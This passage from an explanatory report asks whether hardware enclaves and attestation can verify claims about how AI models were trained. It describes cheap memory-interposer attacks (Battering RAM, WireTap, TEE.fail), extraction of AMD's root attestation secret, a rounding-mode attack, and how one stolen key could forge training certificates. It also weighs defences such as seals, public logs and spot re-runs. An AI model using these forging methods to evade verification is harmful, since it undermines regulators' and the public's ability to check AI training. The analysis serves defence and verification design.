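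The direction of rounding matters in training because training adds many small changes to larger numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 0.004 to 1.00 fifty times. The exact answer is 1.20. If the machine rounds to the nearest value after each addition, the total stays at 1.00, but if it always rounds up, the total reaches 1.50.

Alder and colleagues tested a trained image classifier, so they didn't show that anyone could steer a training run this way. The flaw also affects arithmetic on the CPU, whereas a GPU does its own rounding. But its effect would be hard to notice in a certificate, because the program, data and finished model would all match their listed hashes even though the arithmetic that produced the model was wrong.

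The main packages now have fixes, although the first patches for two of them still let outside software replace some results with an error value. SGX measures the package as part of the program, so a verifier who knows about the flaw can reject the old versions.

### Physical attacks for less than $1,000

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. DDR4 and the newer DDR5 are standards for that memory.

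| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 30 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Products affected | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 |
| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Effect | Access to protected memory, which can expose SGX attestation keys | Forged SGX quotes | Forged SGX and TDX quotes; on AMD, theft of signing keys from inside a virtual machine |
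| Vendors' position | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |

These costs are far lower than expected. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier figure of about $170,000 for equipment of this kind and say that hobbyists can build theirs from second-hand parts. The attacks are also quick. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum essay by a developer at a company that builds on enclaves, reports that WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15, while Schneier's post puts TEE.fail at three minutes. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, which the machine's owner already has.

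KU Leuven, one of the universities behind Battering RAM, says an attacker with access to the motherboard can carry out the attack without leaving a trace. SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD had already issued fixes for BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team that needed only $10 of equipment. Battering RAM got past those fixes.

TEE.fail affects recent products. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that these include its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6, and that the work doesn't change its position. Chuang and colleagues extracted their key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date.

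The same attack undermines confidential GPUs without breaking the GPU itself. The verifier relies on the virtual machine's software to ensure that the machine's quote and the GPU's report come from the same computer. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the quote, they presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. Their programs then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection. A provider could likewise train on ordinary GPUs and certify the run with a GPU report from another computer.

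### When an update doesn't restore trust

Another kind of attack needs only software. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the secret from which an AMD processor derives its attestation keys. The attack works on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. In May 2026 AMD published a security notice about a flaw that contributes to the attack.

AMD had designed these keys so that an update would repair the damage from a break. Each version of the firmware has its own key, and the chip derives them from a chain of secrets, starting at version 255 and working down:

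sᵥ₋₁ = Hash(sᵥ)

Suppose version 7 has a flaw and an attacker obtains its secret, s₇. The attacker can compute s₆ by hashing s₇, but can't compute s₈, because nobody can run a hash backwards. Once AMD releases version 8, verifiers can insist on a signature from the new key. (The real scheme repeats this for several layers of software.)

This protection depends on nobody learning the secret at the top of the chain. Shen and Qin found a way to recover it by running their own code on old firmware. With the secret, they can produce a valid report for any firmware version, including ones AMD hasn't released yet. A verifier can therefore no longer tell from a Milan processor's report whether the machine runs the latest firmware or code the owner wrote.

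AMD told the researchers that it saw no need to act because the attack depends on a flaw it disclosed in 2021. But that flaw is in code built permanently into the chip, and the versioned keys were supposed to protect customers from people who exploit it. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack on only one Milan model and don't claim that it works on later generations. Verifiers could stop accepting Milan processors, but honest companies that own them would then lose their certificates too.

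### What one extracted key can do

Suppose the company that claims to have trained an image model on 2 million licensed photos actually trained it on ordinary machines, using photos it had no right to use. If the company has extracted one attestation key, it can write down the expected measurement of the reviewed program, the hash of the licensed photos, the settings, the hash of its model and the verifier's challenge, then sign them with that key. All five fields will pass the verifier's check, even though the training didn't run in an enclave.

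Forging a training log takes at least some effort, because the checkpoints have to hold up when a verifier re-runs the training. An attacker who holds the attestation key avoids that effort, because the verifier has nothing to re-run and a false statement takes no longer to sign than a true one. The same key can certify any number of runs and deletions that never took place.

The key can come from a machine that was never used for training or kept in the provider's data centre. With Intel's system, Chuang and colleagues could use a single extracted key to certify their own attestation keys and sign reports for any machine. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed at Intel's highest level of trust. A company with 10,000 carefully guarded servers could therefore forge reports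 for any of them with a key extracted from one more server, bought second-hand.

A discovered theft also casts doubt on earlier statements. Suppose a company certified a model in March and an investigator finds the extracted key in December. If somebody can show that the theft happened in September, the March certificate may still be sound. But if the attack left no trace, nobody can date it, and every statement signed with that key since the company got the machine becomes doubtful. Because one key can be used to vouch for others, the doubt may also extend to statements that appear to come from different machines.

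### Revocation and updates

The vendor can revoke a stolen key by announcing that verifiers should no longer accept it. This stops further forgeries only if someone discovers the theft. A provider that forges one certificate every few months gives no obvious sign of it, because each certificate has a valid signature and describes a plausible run.

Updates help against software flaws but not the physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. If the vendor revokes a key and the machine gets a new one, the owner of the machine can extract the new key as well.

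Intel recommends a mode that checks memory for alterations, available on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, as additional protection against attacks such as Battering RAM. This is worth turning on, but it doesn't stop TEE.fail, which works by observing memory traffic.

The vendors could also revoke every affected processor. That would cover nearly all the server enclaves now on sale, and they have no reason to do it while they regard physical attacks as outside their guarantees. The "up to date" status in a quote therefore means that the owner has installed Intel's fixes, but the owner may still be able to get the key.

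### Hosting by someone with no stake

Physical attacks are much harder if the suspected party can't touch the machine. *Proof of Cloud* describes how a verifier can confirm that an enclave is in a particular company's data centre. Many servers contain a security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM), for which the data-centre operator can issue a certificate. The system ties a signed statement from this chip to the enclave's quote, so that a provider can't combine a quote from one machine with a TPM statement from another. The implementation runs on Intel TDX servers at Google Cloud. AMD's enclaves lack some of the records of running software that the system needs.

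The economic argument for trusting the host is that a cloud company that attacked its customers' machines would risk reputation and future revenue worth more than anything it could gain. This seems right for a cloud with thousands of customers and no interest in the result. It is less convincing for training claims, because some of the largest clouds belong to companies that train models themselves, such as Google, which could hardly be a neutral host for a certificate about Gemini.

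At present, a verifier often can't tell who the host is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* finds that Amazon and Microsoft sign statements that a machine is theirs, but that Google had no such signature for its Intel and AMD virtual machines. The author could run Google's published firmware at home and get an attestation quote that looked the same as one from Google's cloud. Amazon does sign, but its system doesn't encrypt memory, so its security relies entirely on Amazon.

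Intel has specified a format called Platform Ownership Endorsement, which would let any hosting company sign a statement that it controls a given processor. The essay calls it the most important near-term development, but the tools for it weren't yet available at the time of writing. For a training claim, someone other than the provider would have to sign the endorsement. A company that trains in its own data centre could truthfully sign one itself, but that would only confirm that the company under suspicion has the machine.

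Even if the host is neutral, one of its employees could attack the hardware. KU Leuven names data-centre maintenance staff as possible attackers, and a provider with a $100 million model at stake could afford a large bribe. Big data centres have guards, cameras and biometric locks, which make such an attack risky for everyone involved, but a smaller host may have much less security.

### Seals and inspections

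A provider that insists on keeping its own machines could let the verifier seal them. Occasional inspections without seals would achieve very little, because an inspector who came the day after an attack would find an ordinary server. If installing the equipment and extracting a key takes 45 minutes, there is about a 0.1% chance that one of twelve surprise visits a year would happen during the attack.

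A tamper-evident enclosure would instead show whether someone had opened the machine since the inspector's last visit. It has to be in place before the provider first gets the processor, since a key extracted earlier remains useful. It also makes repairs awkward, because replacing a faulty memory module means breaking the seal and calling the inspector, which would happen often in a cluster with thousands of servers.

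Seals are useful only if the verifier keeps a list of the sealed processors and rejects quotes from all others. Otherwise the provider can extract a key from an unsealed machine and leave the sealed ones alone. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists for processors in physically secure places, and say that several blockchain projects are introducing them. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of enclave users, has people visit hosting companies to confirm which processors are there. This is slow because every processor has to be checked, but a regulator concerned with a few large training clusters might manage it.

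A physical seal would not have stopped Shen and Qin's attack, because the attack uses the server's own management functions. Physical protection and up-to-date software can't substitute for each other, and a Milan processor would fail the verifier's test even inside a perfect enclosure.

### Two vendors, public logs and re-runs

Requiring signatures from two chip makers adds less protection than two independent systems would, because the makers' systems have similar weaknesses. TEE.fail worked against both Intel and AMD because both encrypt memory deterministically, and the equipment costs under $1,000 for either. Confidential GPUs already involve a second vendor, yet Chuang and colleagues got past NVIDIA's check without breaking its chip. A second signature helps only if it would expose a false claim in the first, and the borrowed GPU report shows how difficult that is to arrange.

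A stronger check is to have two operators repeat the same work and each publish a hash of the result. If even one is honest, the hashes would reveal a discrepancy. But this doubles the cost of training, both operators have to see the data, and honest results will match exactly only if the operators control rounding differences between their chips.

A public log with timestamps costs much less. If the provider has to log each statement when it is made, someone who steals the key later can't backdate one. With such a log, the March certificate in the example above could still be trusted, provided the theft really took place in September. The log doesn't help against a provider that had the key all along, since that provider can log false statements on time.

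The log becomes more useful when the verifier also re-runs some of the training. The provider publishes signed hashes of its checkpoints and batches during the run, and the verifier later repeats a few randomly chosen steps. A provider with an extracted key can sign any hashes, but to pass this check it also needs checkpoints and batches that match them, and the chosen steps must reproduce when re-run.

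This doesn't rely on the chip maker, so it is the best check here on whether the claimed work took place. It is much weaker for claims about data, because a few random draws will probably miss the handful of altered batches that would hide a disputed photo. It also brings back proof-of-learning's problems with storage, disclosure and tolerance.

### Enclaves without secrets

Guo and colleagues instead make the certificate independent of whether the enclave's memory stays secret. They designed ExclaveFL for federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without showing each other their data. Any of them could skip a step, such as removing personal details from its records, and claim to have done it.

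Each organisation runs its part in what Guo and colleagues call an exclave. It protects the calculation from interference but does not hide it, so its owner can read everything in memory. The signing key stays in hardware, for example in a security processor, and no software handles it. After every step, the hardware signs a record with hashes of the input data, the code and the output data. An auditor joins these records into a graph of the whole training process and checks the graph against the claim, for example that every data set went through the cleaning program before training.

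This suits training claims well because a provider that certifies its own model already knows the data and weights, so the enclave doesn't need to hide them from the provider. It only has to compute correctly and sign accurate records. An owner who used TEE.fail to watch the memory would learn nothing that helps forge a record, because the key never appears there.

An owner who can also alter memory while the program runs can change the result before the hardware signs it, and Intel describes Battering RAM as giving an attacker both read and write access. Alder and colleagues make a similar point about their floating-point attack, which could defeat designs of this kind because it corrupts results without revealing any secret. Guo and colleagues mention AMD's security processor as a place for signing keys, but Shen and Qin extracted the root secret from that processor on Milan.

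Exclaves also don't exist yet in their full form, because chip makers would first have to make small changes to their proprietary firmware. The prototype instead runs on existing AMD hardware with a TPM simulated in software, which gives slightly weaker protection. Training in it was less than 12% slower than without any protection, a modest slowdown for an approach that removes the kind of leak behind most key thefts.

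### The vendor and the state

All of these systems rely on the chip maker's root certificate. A vendor that wanted to help a provider cheat could issue a certificate for a key of its choice, and verifiers would accept whatever that key signed. Vendors have strong commercial reasons not to do this, since one exposed case would make the rest of their certificates suspect. But they also sell chips to the companies whose claims they certify, and they decide which weaknesses to repair. AMD's reply to Shen and Qin shows that a verifier can do little when the vendor disagrees about what needs fixing.

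A government might also compel a vendor or a cloud company to help. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points to national security letters, which are US demands for records that the recipient usually may not disclose having received. The government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. The author suspects that Intel and AMD keep their processors' root secrets and could be forced to hand them over, but calls this speculative. US law limits these letters to certain kinds of customer records, so a demand for signing keys would probably need a different legal basis.

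This is a remote worry in a copyright dispute between two American companies, but it matters much more for an international agreement on AI, where each government wants to check what the other's companies have trained. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so a Chinese inspector would have to accept that the US government can pressure the companies behind every signature. A public log of all certificates that vendors issue would make an extra one easier to spot, and re-running randomly chosen training steps would provide some evidence outside any vendor's control.

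Some researchers want to remove the need to trust the vendor. The Trustless TEE Initiative plans enclaves with a published design, so that outsiders could check the finished chip against it with a non-destructive scan. One of its projects would regenerate the key from tiny variations in the silicon instead of storing it, and probing tends to destroy those variations. That project alone will take about four years, and the complete enclave still needs a feasibility study.
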